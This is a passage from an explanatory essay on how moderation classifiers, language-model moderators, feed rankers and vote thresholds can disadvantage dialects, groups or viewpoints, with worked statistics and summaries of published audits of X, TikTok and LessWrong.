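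Most datasets then combine several people's labels by averaging them or taking a majority vote. Voting reduces the errors that labellers make independently, but not those that come from a prejudice they share. If three labellers each wrongly mark a random 20% of the acceptable posts in dialect A, the majority will be wrong about only 10.4% of those posts on average. But if all three mark the same 20% wrongly because they misunderstand the same expressions, the majority will also be wrong about 20%.

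A majority vote can also discard the judgement of the labellers who understand a post best. If two of six labellers speak the dialect and recognise a greeting, but the other four take it for an insult, the dataset records only "abusive". The 2021 paper by Sap and colleagues recommends keeping the distribution of labels and training models to predict it. This costs more because each post needs enough labellers to reveal a pattern, and the platform still has to decide whose reading counts when it acts on the post.

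### Training the classifier

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to follow labellers' views into a classifier in *Like trainer, like bot?*. They used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten paid workers. They trained 30 classifiers on these ratings, ten on men's labels, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, then tested them on comments not used in training. The table gives the true positive rates, the share of comments labelled toxic that the classifiers caught.

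| Classifier trained on | Tested against women's labels | Tested against men's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men's labels | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Women's labels | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Both types of classifier matched men's judgements of toxicity better than women's, but whose labels they were trained on made little difference. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that labellers' views pass into a classifier through training. Women agreed with one another slightly less than men did, which may have made their labels harder to predict. Binns and colleagues described the gap as more false positives when the classifiers were tested against women's judgements. But the true positive rate was lower, which means the classifiers missed more of the comments women had labelled toxic, and they correctly passed acceptable comments at similar rates for both sexes. The researchers cautioned that they were not trying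 to draw general conclusions about gender and offence, and they did not conclude that automated moderation is sexist. They offered a method, which is to change who labels the training and test data and compare the resulting errors.

The evidence on dialect is stronger. In their 2019 paper, Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on each of two sets of labelled tweets. Among tweets not labelled offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Among tweets not labelled abusive, the second wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively. These were mistakes by the labellers' own standard, so these classifiers, unlike the one in the worked example, did more than copy their labels. Dialect and label were correlated in the training data (0.42 for AAE and "offensive" in the first set), so the classifiers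 probably came to use the dialect itself as evidence of offence.

A check of overall accuracy would have missed this. The first classifier was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. On a separate collection of tweets, the classifiers marked AAE tweets as offensive or abusive more than twice as often as white-aligned ones, which is the source of the figure Cobbe cites. That comparison assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, and it relies on software that infers dialect from word choice. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets, so the problem was not limited to one set of labellers.

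Removing information about race from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because other features act as *proxies* for race. Hellström and colleagues give the example of area codes, and the spelling in a post can also be a proxy. *Adversarial training* goes further by penalising a classifier if a second model can predict the dialect from its internal calculations. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques*, one version of this method left the gap almost unchanged and raised the false positive rates to 5.0% for AAE and 3.4% for white-aligned English.

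Training on more text in African American English looks more promising. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) describes an emotion-detection model whose false positive rate was 25% on texts with few features of the dialect and 60% on texts with many. Further training that took account of dialect made models fairer on such texts without causing major errors elsewhere. But detecting anger is a different task from moderation, and someone has to collect and label the additional texts.

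### Thresholds, penalties and retraining

A single threshold can affect groups differently if the classifier tends to give one group higher scores. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested an open toxicity classifier on sentences in eleven languages. Two of the three work for a company that builds safety systems, but they tested only openly available ones. The harmless sentences resembled hate speech on the surface, so the error rates are higher than they would be for ordinary posts. The typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 41.9% of the harmless French sentences and 57.8% of the Portuguese ones. It also missed 54.3% of the French sentences that expressed hatred without slurs or explicit insults, compared with 24.6% of the Portuguese ones, so French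 speakers got less protection.

Setting a separate threshold for each language would help, provided the platform has enough labelled posts in each. Doing this for dialects of the same language is more awkward, because the platform would have to guess each author's dialect, and with it often the author's race, and then treat posts with identical scores differently. With a higher threshold for one dialect, the platform would also miss more abuse written in it, and Sabadin and colleagues warn that this reduces protection for the dialect's own speakers.

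The ranking penalty determines how many readers a falsely flagged post loses. If the platform in the worked example removed a quarter of a flagged post's reach instead of half, posts in the two dialects would lose 5% and 2.5% of their reach to false flags. The gap would halve with no change to the classifier, but flagged posts that really were abusive would keep three quarters of their reach. Outsiders can do this calculation only if the platform publishes its penalties, as X has done with many of its weights.

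Platforms also retrain their systems on what users do, which depends partly on what the systems showed them. Dialect A's posts now get 90 views on average instead of 100. Even if readers like them as much as before, the posts collect 10% fewer likes, and a ranker trained on raw counts could treat them as less appealing. If every round of retraining cut each dialect's reach by the same proportion again, dialect A would have 72.9% of its original reach after three rounds and dialect B would have 85.7%. Counting likes per view avoids much of this error. Platforms can also show a random sample of posts, although users then get some posts they don't want. Neither remedy removes the prejudices that users express through votes and reports.

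Flags can also affect later models. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) explains that the filters developers use to remove apparently harmful text from language models' training data disproportionately remove text by or about minorities, so the next model has less of their writing to learn from. If a platform uses that model as a moderator, the old classifier's mistakes can return even though none of its labellers worked on the new system. Hellström and colleagues call this *inherited bias*.

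### Language models as moderators

Many platforms now use large language models to moderate posts. They can put the moderation policy in the model's instructions and ask whether a post breaks it, instead of training a classifier on thousands of labelled examples. This makes the policy easier to inspect and change. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that written policies and newer models reduce some biased errors, but that other errors persist or become concentrated in particular groups.

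A policy on its own can still produce many false flags. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, gave three models a written policy and tested them on posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. The test included 137 posts that mentioned a protected group but that labellers had not classed as hate speech, though some were offensive in other ways. The models marked between 41% and 55% of these posts as hate speech. A more powerful model then studied the errors on 480 labelled posts and wrote about ten additional rules, with exceptions that the moderator had to check first. With these rules, the false positive rates fell to between 17% and 34%.

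The improvement was uneven. The model that benefited most stopped wrongly flagging posts about women, gay people and refugees, but it still wrongly flagged 7 of 11 posts about Jewish people and 8 of 23 about Black people. On another dataset, the additional rules raised false positives from two to five out of only 27 relevant posts (from 7% to 19%). The rules for that dataset mainly targeted hate that the model was missing. The rules came from human labels, so a platform that uses this method needs labellers it can trust, even though it no longer trains the moderator itself.

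Reclaimed slurs are harder to handle with a rule, because the same words can express affection or contempt. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared eight systems' judgements of 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, with those of people from the communities concerned. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The systems did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped four systems and made two worse. One of the four improved largely because it became more lenient towards both uses, which would also let more abuse through. The audit included GPT-4o, Llama 3 and other models that are now old, so its results may understate what the best current models can do.

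Some of the bias seems to disappear in newer models. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four recent models on 421 sentence templates, changing only the group named. The models rarely flagged a harmless sentence about one group while passing the same sentence about another. Most of the apparent gap in false flags on the full test set came from reclaimed slurs, which the set included for only some groups.

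But two of the models missed hateful sentences about women more often than identical sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Researchers had already found the same weakness in classifiers in 2021. The models' explanations often described hatred of women as dislike of an individual. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. With that definition, which didn't mention immigrants, one model missed more hatred of immigrants than before. Abuse that a system misses may drive women away from the discussion, even though it doesn't directly reduce their reach.

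Larger models can also widen the gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a model gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one, where 50% would be chance. The average over nine languages was 65% for a small moderation model and 81% for a larger one from the same family. In Arabic the figure rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 54%. These models were built to check requests to chatbots, so a system designed for social media might do better.

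*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with topics. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrongly flagged fewer comments than weaker models. But when the researchers asked it to imagine who wrote the comments it had wrongly flagged, and in what situation, its answers were more skewed than theirs towards certain topics, especially politics. The imagined scenes don't show directly why the model flagged a comment. In a separate test, however, adding a topic cue before a comment changed the false positive rate.

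Some current filters still treat dialects differently. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators, which block requests for harmful pictures. A filter called PromptGuard blocked 43.6% of harmless requests in African American English, 23.4 percentage points more than in standard English. Another method, SLD, blocked 0.6% and showed no such penalty, so the penalty is avoidable, at least for this task.

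A platform that replaces its human labellers with a model may exchange one set of biases for another. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, instructed models to adopt left-wing or right-wing personas. Overall accuracy barely changed, but how readily a model labelled content harmful varied with its persona's politics. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, compared human labellers with models given personas and found that both were biased, in significantly different ways.

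### Bias without prejudice

A system can disadvantage a group even if nobody involved is prejudiced. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives an example from the Toronto area, where school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. There were not enough teachers at first, so pupils whose surnames began with Z waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The overwhelming majority of them were Chinese-Canadian. The harm came from using alphabetical order to allocate scarce teachers. The names were accurate, so correcting the data would not have helped.

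Places near the top of a feed are also scarce, and a ranker that maximises engagement can distribute them unequally even without labellers. Suppose everyone reads the majority dialect easily, but only 20% of readers read the minority dialect easily. If readers reply to 5% of posts in a dialect they read easily and to 1% of other posts, the average reply rate is 5% for majority posts and 1.8% for minority posts (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%). A ranker that gives everyone the same feed will put the minority posts lower. One that predicts each reader's replies will still show them to the 20%, but rarely to anyone else.

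The personalised ranker is biased if equally good posts should have an equal chance of reaching people outside the author's own group, but not if posts should go to the people most likely to reply. The reply data look the same whether readers skip the posts because the spelling is unfamiliar or because they look down on the people who write that way, so the ranker's records can't show whether prejudice played a part.

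Developers can often learn more about a classifier's bias by asking people who know the dialect to relabel a sample of the training posts, then retraining the classifier and comparing the errors. If the gap shrinks, the old labels were at least partly responsible, though they may reflect unfamiliarity with the dialect rather than hostility towards its speakers. If the gap stays, the cause may be the choice of examples, the training method or the threshold. Stinson separates where a bias is located from who is responsible for it, because programmers' good intentions are little evidence of whether their model is biased.

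Premise 1 is about prejudice, so it does not cover a ranker that disadvantages a dialect only because fewer readers understand it. The ranker could still be a censor under the biased-sorting definition, but a critic would have to defend the standard by which its results are unjustified instead of pointing to anyone's prejudice.

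## Testing whether a gap in visibility is bias

A gap in visibility exists when an author's posts reach fewer people than a rival's, or fewer than they used to. To test whether the gap is bias, an investigator must choose a standard to measure it against before collecting any data.

### Choosing a standard

The obvious standard for judging a gap in visibility is a neutral ranking, though one may not exist. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, defines neutrality by a system's purpose. A search engine's purpose is to give relevant results, so it is neutral only if no value other than relevance affects how it ranks pages. Google fell short of this when, according to the European Union, its search engine unfairly favoured the company's own shopping service over competitors such as Foundem, a small price-comparison site. The EU fined Google €2.42 billion.

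Phillips-Brown argues that no search engine can be completely neutral, because relevance has several dimensions. Suppose a curious child searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and describes an obscure one, while another briefly covers Hurricane Katrina. The first page is more informative, but the second is about a better-known storm. Relevance alone doesn't determine how to weigh detail against fame, so the order has to depend on some other value.

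Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem. If a newspaper can interview only one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, drawing a name gives the Democrats a one-in-three chance, while drawing a party first gives them one in two. Phillips-Brown accepts that a searcher's precise purpose may settle how to weight the different dimensions. Some philosophers also doubt that having several dimensions ever makes things impossible to compare.

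Feeds have the same difficulty. Facebook has said its feed aims to show people what most interests them, but people show interest in different ways, and that aim doesn't determine how much a reply should count compared with a like.

Some complaints of bias still make sense. In Phillips-Brown's terms, an outside value *overrides* relevance when it puts a less relevant page above a more relevant one, as the EU found that Google had done. It *supplements* relevance when it decides the order of pages that relevance can't rank. A company can avoid overriding relevance, so critics can object to the overriding itself. But every search engine has to supplement relevance somehow, so there critics can object only to the particular value it uses.

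A search engine that weights fame heavily will rank pages about a little-known party low, even if another weighting that captures relevance equally well would have ranked them higher. Phillips-Brown thinks this party has some standing to complain even if political values played no part in the design, whereas a party whose pages are less relevant under every weighting does not. A platform therefore can't fully answer a charge of political bias by showing that it ignored politics.

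The dialect classifier doesn't fit this account neatly. It fails at its own task when it flags a greeting as an insult, but the cause may be an error about what the words mean rather than a value. In this case, an investigator can count the classifier's mistakes against the platform's own rule. But showing that a system is biased doesn't settle whether anyone should change it. Phillips-Brown points out that a search engine rightly overrides relevance when it withholds child abuse images.

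### Comparing error rates

Two groups' flag counts can differ because one group breaks the rule more often, as in an earlier example, or because the classifier makes more mistakes about one group. The table gives an invented example of each. In both, groups A and B write 10,000 posts each, and the classifier catches 80% of the posts that break the rule.

| | Case 1, group A | Case 1, group B | Case 2, group A | Case 2, group B |
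|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Rule-breaking posts flagged | 400 | 1,200 | 400 | 400 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 190 | 170 | 190 | 570 |
| All flags | 590 | 1,370 | 590 | 970 |
| Share of flags that are mistakes | 32% | 12% | 32% | 59% |

In case 1, group B gets 780 more flags than group A, but an acceptable post has the same 2% chance of being flagged in either group. In case 2, the gap is only 380 flags, but it consists entirely of mistaken flags. Someone who saw only the totals would probably mistake case 1 for the more biased one.

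The investigator also has to decide which error rate matters. Members of group A could complain about case 1, because 32% of the flags on their posts are mistakes, compared with 12% for group B. To make those shares equal while still catching 80% of violations in both groups, the classifier would have to flag 570 of group B's 8,500 acceptable posts, or 6.7%, which would make the false positive rates unequal. The false positive rate is the better measure of whether acceptable speech loses its audience, because it is the chance that an acceptable post is flagged.

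Measuring how often a classifier wrongly flags each group's posts requires a large enough random sample of acceptable posts, including those the classifier left alone. If the true rates are 2% and 6%, a check of 100 acceptable posts from each group would find about two and six wrongful flags, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 500 posts from each group, the counts would be about 10 and 30, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

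Larger samples don't help if the people who judge which posts are acceptable misread the dialect in the same way the original labellers did. Outsiders also often can't see which posts a platform has demoted. Even the review that Meta commissioned of its treatment of Arabic and Hebrew posts was done without knowing how often posts actually broke the rules.

A dispute over Twitter's suspensions resembles case 1. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second.

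But people who used the Trump hashtag had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Because fact-checkers might be biased, the researchers asked politically balanced groups of ordinary people to rate the sites, and the difference remained. They found similar associations between conservatism and sharing low-quality news in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries from 2016 to 2023.

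The researchers concluded that even a politically neutral policy against misinformation would lead to more suspensions of conservatives, so unequal suspensions aren't evidence of bias. They didn't conclude that Twitter was unbiased. Their analysis can't rule out bias because a link to a low-quality news site is only a proxy for breaking a rule, and Twitter may have suspended some accounts for other reasons. A more direct test would compare how Twitter treated Trump and Biden supporters who had broken the same rules equally often.

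Two members of the same team later used judgements that don't rely on experts. X's Community Notes lets users propose notes on misleading posts, and an algorithm rates a note helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. Of the 19,569 rated helpful, 69.8% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats.

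Renault and colleagues then checked whether Republicans post more. In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats had written more. They also considered whether hostile contributors were targeting Republicans. If contributors had proposed notes on Republicans' posts indiscriminately, a smaller share of those notes should have won approval from both sides. Raters found 10.4% of them helpful, compared with 6.8% of notes on Democrats' posts. This is good evidence of a difference in behaviour, though the data leave out misleading posts on which nobody proposed a note.

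### Matching pairs of posts

Another way to deal with different base rates is to hold the content constant. The investigator writes two versions of each message that differ only in the feature being tested, such as the dialect, and submits both to the classifier. Wang and Song used this method with sentence templates that changed only the group named.

Only the pairs in which the classifier flags one version and passes the other help show whether it treats the dialects differently. Suppose an investigator tests 200 pairs. The classifier passes both versions of 160 and flags both versions of 10. In the other 30 it flags just one version, and in 24 of those it flags the version in dialect A. If dialect made no difference, the 30 should divide roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur about once in 700 tests.

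The matched-pair method depends on the two versions meaning the same thing. A sentence translated word for word into a dialect may sound odd to the people who speak it, and a term that is friendly in one dialect may have no equivalent in the other. Matched pairs show how a classifier treats wording, but not how many readers an author lost, which depends on how often real authors use that wording and what the platform does after a flag.

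A comparison of the same post in two dialects is harder to control on a live platform. Two accounts have different histories and followers, and a spam filter may penalise whichever version appears second. Randomising the order and using many accounts helps, but if readers prefer one dialect, a ranker that learns from their reactions will soon treat the two versions differently. An investigator who wants to isolate the classifier should therefore test it directly, if the platform allows it.

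### Comparing a feed with a chronological one

Researchers can measure how ranking affects real posts by comparing an algorithmic feed with one that shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen group, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on the chronological feed. Because Twitter chose the group at random, researchers could attribute differences in what the two groups saw to the algorithm.

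*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021) found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) points out that the Twitter study detected no significant association between an individual politician's party and that politician's amplification. A few members who do very well can raise a party's total, so a conservative politician could not infer much about their own reach from it.

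During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Many people concluded that feed algorithms have little political influence.

An experiment on X had a different result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid US users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They worked without X's cooperation. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About three quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological feed, so the researchers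 could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. The table gives the average share of each kind of post. The categories overlap, since an activist's post can also be conservative.

| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
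| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm increased the share of conservative posts more than that of liberal ones, both in percentage points and in proportion. But liberal and conservative activists both gained, and the largest change was the fall in posts from news organisations. Liberal and conservative outlets each lost more than half their share. Comparing only left and right would miss this loss.

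Switching the algorithm on also changed opinions. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small for an individual but could matter across millions of users. Party identification and hostility between the parties didn't change.

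Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these effects. People who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one held much the same opinions as those who stayed. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain this. Users newly exposed to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in the chronological feed too. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in this group's chronological feeds was 9.0 percentage points higher than in those of people who had never switched.

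This may also explain why the Meta experiment found no effect on attitudes, since it tested only the removal of an algorithm that people had already used. The explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the others in ways that nobody measured. They were older and better educated, though the results held after adjusting for such differences. The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on is based on about 1,200 people, and it seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected.

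The experiment does not show that X intended the tilt. The researchers compared the contents of two feeds and their effects on readers, and a ranker designed to favour conservatives could produce the same figures as one designed only to increase engagement. Some evidence supports the engagement explanation. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one, and Twitter's algorithm already favoured the right before Musk bought the company.

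Other comparisons with chronological feeds also suggest that engagement plays a part. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that Twitter's algorithm amplified tweets expressing anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found that accounts gained more visibility if they posted more agitating content or if Musk, the platform's owner, replied to or reposted them. Right-leaning accounts may have benefited for those reasons and not because of their politics. Still, Musk chose whom to promote, and these data can't show whether he did so to favour one side.

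The chronological feed isn't a neutral standard either, because an account that posts ten times a day gets ten times as many places in it as one that posts once. News organisations tend to post often, so part of what they lose under the algorithm may be an advantage that chronological order gave them. A critic who calls their 11.3% share under the algorithm biased has to explain why the right share is nearer the 26.7% they get in chronological order.

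Whether an account's posts are amplified also depends on who is reading. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, far-left participants saw 21.8% more of the posts by far-left accounts they followed than they would have without the algorithm. For right-leaning accounts the estimate was 11.2% less, although the margin of error included no change. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compared the timelines of left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts with those of politically balanced ones. The left-leaning accounts saw much less of some people's posts, including Musk's. An author could truthfully report that X hides their posts from one audience, while a follower with similar views sees more of them than before.

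### Looking for shadow bans from outside

Feed experiments measure average differences between groups, so they can't show whether a platform has restricted a particular user's account. But some restrictions leave traces that outsiders can check. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020), Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan checked more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for three such restrictions. Twitter might omit an account from its suggestions, omit it from search results even when someone typed its exact name, or replace its tweets with a notice that they were unavailable.

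Twitter denied shadow banning and blamed bugs for some restrictions. Le Merrer and colleagues found restricted accounts in every population they studied. The rate was 0.50% in the networks around French members of parliament and 2.34% in those around randomly chosen users. Restricted accounts clustered. In the randomly chosen networks, about 17% of a restricted account's neighbours were restricted, compared with 2% of an unrestricted account's neighbours. The researchers judged that a bug affecting users at random was statistically unlikely to produce this pattern.

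Their method reliably detects restrictions but not the reasons for them. A bug triggered by a certain kind of behaviour, a deliberate rule against spam networks and a classifier biased against a dialect would all affect people who interact with one another. A later study of about 25,000 US accounts, which Ibrahim and Girmay summarise, found that shadow bans were rare and concentrated among accounts that looked like bots. Neither audit could detect posts that Twitter merely ranked lower, so the low rates don't show that demotion was rare.

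Outsiders testing for demotion usually have to compare view counts, and Ibrahim and Girmay show how badly this can go wrong. In April 2026 they recorded the views of 2,753 TikTok videos every hour, which gave them 556,946 observations of views per follower. The videos came from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three topics: US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. When they used every hourly observation to compare the two sides of the Israel–Palestine debate, pro-Palestinian videos seemed to get less reach, and the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

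That figure is meaningless because the test treated repeated measurements of the same video as independent. Measuring one person's height a hundred times doesn't give you a sample of a hundred people. When Ibrahim and Girmay used one value per account, the difference was close to zero and far from significant. They also shuffled the political labels at random among accounts, which removed any real effect of politics. The test on hourly data still produced a significant difference 95% of the time, while the test on accounts did so about 4% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance.

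The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their political opinions. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel account, and large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower. When the recording began, pro-Israel videos were typically 128 hours old and had had days to collect views, while the pro-Palestinian ones were less than an hour old. Most of the pro-Palestinian videos were in Arabic. A fair comparison would use accounts of similar size and videos of the same age and language, and would count each account once.

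This result doesn't show that TikTok is unbiased. Only 25 accounts posted relevant videos about Israel and Palestine, and 31 about Trump, so the study could rule out only large differences. A serious penalty would still fit the data. At the largest, an account picked at random from the favoured side would get more views per follower than one picked from the other side about three times out of four. Too few accounts posted about immigration enforcement to support any conclusion. Views also depend on what people choose to watch, which outsiders can't separate from what the platform shows them.

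Pro-Palestinian and anti-Trump videos got more likes, shares and saves per view than videos from the other side. Ibrahim and Girmay think these engaged audiences explain the appearance of a shadow ban better than suppression does. But a demoted video could also get more engagement per view if the platform showed it only to its creator's keenest supporters, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of reach.

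Audits that use automated test accounts have further problems. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier results were hard to reproduce and soon stopped being valid. TikTok banned five of the test accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it finished. In Italy, it banned them so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit. A shadow-banned test account will give misleading results, so the researchers recommend checking the accounts for shadow bans afterwards.

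### What users believe and how they respond

Most users who suspect a shadow ban rely on simpler evidence. Ibrahim and Girmay cite a representative US survey from 2022 in which users most often diagnosed their own shadow ban from a drop in engagement (44%), followed by looking for their posts from a second account (42%). In interviews conducted by other researchers, users treated a difference in views between two similar posts as definitive proof of a shadow ban.

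A drop in engagement is weak evidence because it can have many other causes. If someone suspects that a platform has removed an account from search, checking from a second account is better, since Le Merrer and colleagues used much the same test. This check is of little use for a personalised feed, where two accounts would see different posts anyway.

Users have some reason to be suspicious, however. Platforms do reduce the visibility of posts that are offensive but within the rules, and some have denied doing so. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) notes that platforms typically tell neither the author nor the viewers. Still, demotion may not be the reason a particular user lost readers.

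People who expect a penalty often change how they write. Creators on TikTok, for example, write "unalive" instead of "kill" to test and evade the filters they believe exist. If views then rise, the cause may be some other difference between the old and new posts. A creator could test this better by preparing 40 similar posts and tossing a coin for each to decide whether it uses the plain word or the coded one. A test of that size would reveal only a large effect, and even a clear difference could come from viewers reacting to the wording.

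Coded wording also makes bias harder to measure. Researchers who search for posts by keyword will miss the coded ones. If the people most afraid of a filter stop using the plain words, which is the self-censorship Cobbe warned of, the remaining posts no longer represent what the group would have said. The filter may then appear harmless because it has little left to flag.

Telling users about restrictions would remove some of the guesswork. An X user who qualifies for the "Under the Hood" file can now look for a label on a post instead of inferring one from its view count. If there is a label, the user still has to find out whether X gives the same label to similar posts by other people.

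## Telling it apart from downvotes and user reports

An author can also lose readers when other users downvote or report a post. Few people would call one downvote censorship, since the voter is only giving an opinion and everyone can still read the post. But many sites hide a post or restrict its author after enough downvotes, and the voters may not have wanted that.

Users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum have argued about this for years. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The EA Forum, which copied LessWrong's voting system, serves a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. On both sites, votes raise or lower a post's score, and a user's *karma* is the sum of the votes on everything they have written.

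### The vote, the total and the rule

In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (2009), LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that online communities decline because they tolerate bad comments. In his account, one tiresome newcomer lowers the level of discussion, the best members leave, and fewer good ones join. He told readers to downvote without worrying about being accused of censorship, and bet that when they hesitate over a comment that seems bad, it is bad at least nine times in ten.

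That figure is a guess. Even if it is right, adding up many votes corrects the remaining mistakes only if readers make them independently, as with labellers' votes.

In an early LessWrong thread, one user argued that downvoting there was hardly censorship because it took several downvotes to hide a comment, the site left a marker in its place, and readers could switch the hiding off. Others replied that people pile on to comments with negative scores and pay less attention to their authors afterwards.

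A reader's vote expresses an opinion, and the sum of the votes shows how opinions divided. The site's designers wrote a separate rule that uses this sum to move a comment down the page, hide it or limit how often its author can post.

Sites set different rules for when downvotes hide a post or comment. On LessWrong, a post with a score of −5 disappears by default even from the page that lists all posts, according to a reply, apparently from the site's staff, to TurnTrout's *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*. In *What is the threshold for hide low karma*, an older exchange about a page of daily posts, someone gave the cut-off as −5, then corrected it to −10. Slashdot lets readers choose their own threshold, and setting it to −1 shows every comment. The same votes can therefore hide a comment on one site and leave it visible on another. Sites also choose how to order comments,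 and *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (Böwing and Gildersleve, 2024) examines how different ranking algorithms serve the preferences of journalists and readers.

A rule can also let one voter go beyond expressing an opinion and hide a discussion. LessWrong once hid whole discussions beneath heavily downvoted comments. One user admitted to searching further up a thread for a comment at −3 and downvoting it, so that a comment eight levels below vanished from the list of recent comments. The user had nothing against either author but wanted to see less of that kind of discussion. This comes close to censorship as Cohen and Cohen define it, because the user meant to keep the discussion from other readers, though they could still find it. It doesn't meet Messina's definition, because the user thought the discussion was worthless, not dangerous, unorthodox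 or costly.

### Two hundred readers

When downvotes hide a comment, usually nobody planned to hide it. Suppose 200 readers vote, each vote counts for one point, and the site hides any comment with a final score of −6 or lower. That takes at least 103 downvotes. If each reader is equally likely to vote up or down, the site hides the comment about 36% of the time. If each reader has a 55% chance of voting down, that rises to about 86%. A typical result is then 110 downvotes and 90 upvotes, and the site hides the comment from everyone who keeps the default setting, even though 90 people wanted others to see it.

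Changing the rule changes these chances, even if the readers vote exactly as before:

| The site hides the comment if | No leaning | 55% chance of each downvote |
|---|---|---|
| The score is −6 or lower | 36% | 86% |
| The score is −10 or lower | 26% | 78% |
| The score is −20 or lower | 9% | 53% |
| At least 60% of votes are down | 0.3% | 9% |

A 60% rule would still hide a comment that readers clearly dislike. If each reader had a 70% chance of voting it down, the site would hide it more than 99% of the time. With a fixed score, a mildly unpopular view is also more likely to be hidden in a busy discussion than in a quiet one. With only 20 voters and a cut-off of −6, the chance of a comment being hidden is 13% if voters have no leaning and 25% if they lean against it.

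The example assumes that everyone votes before the site acts. If the site hides the comment as soon as its running score reaches −6, and nobody sees it after that, the chance of it being hidden rises to 67% without a leaning and 95% with it, because an unlucky run of early votes can hide a comment that later readers would have voted back up. Real sites fall between these two cases, because some readers open hidden comments.

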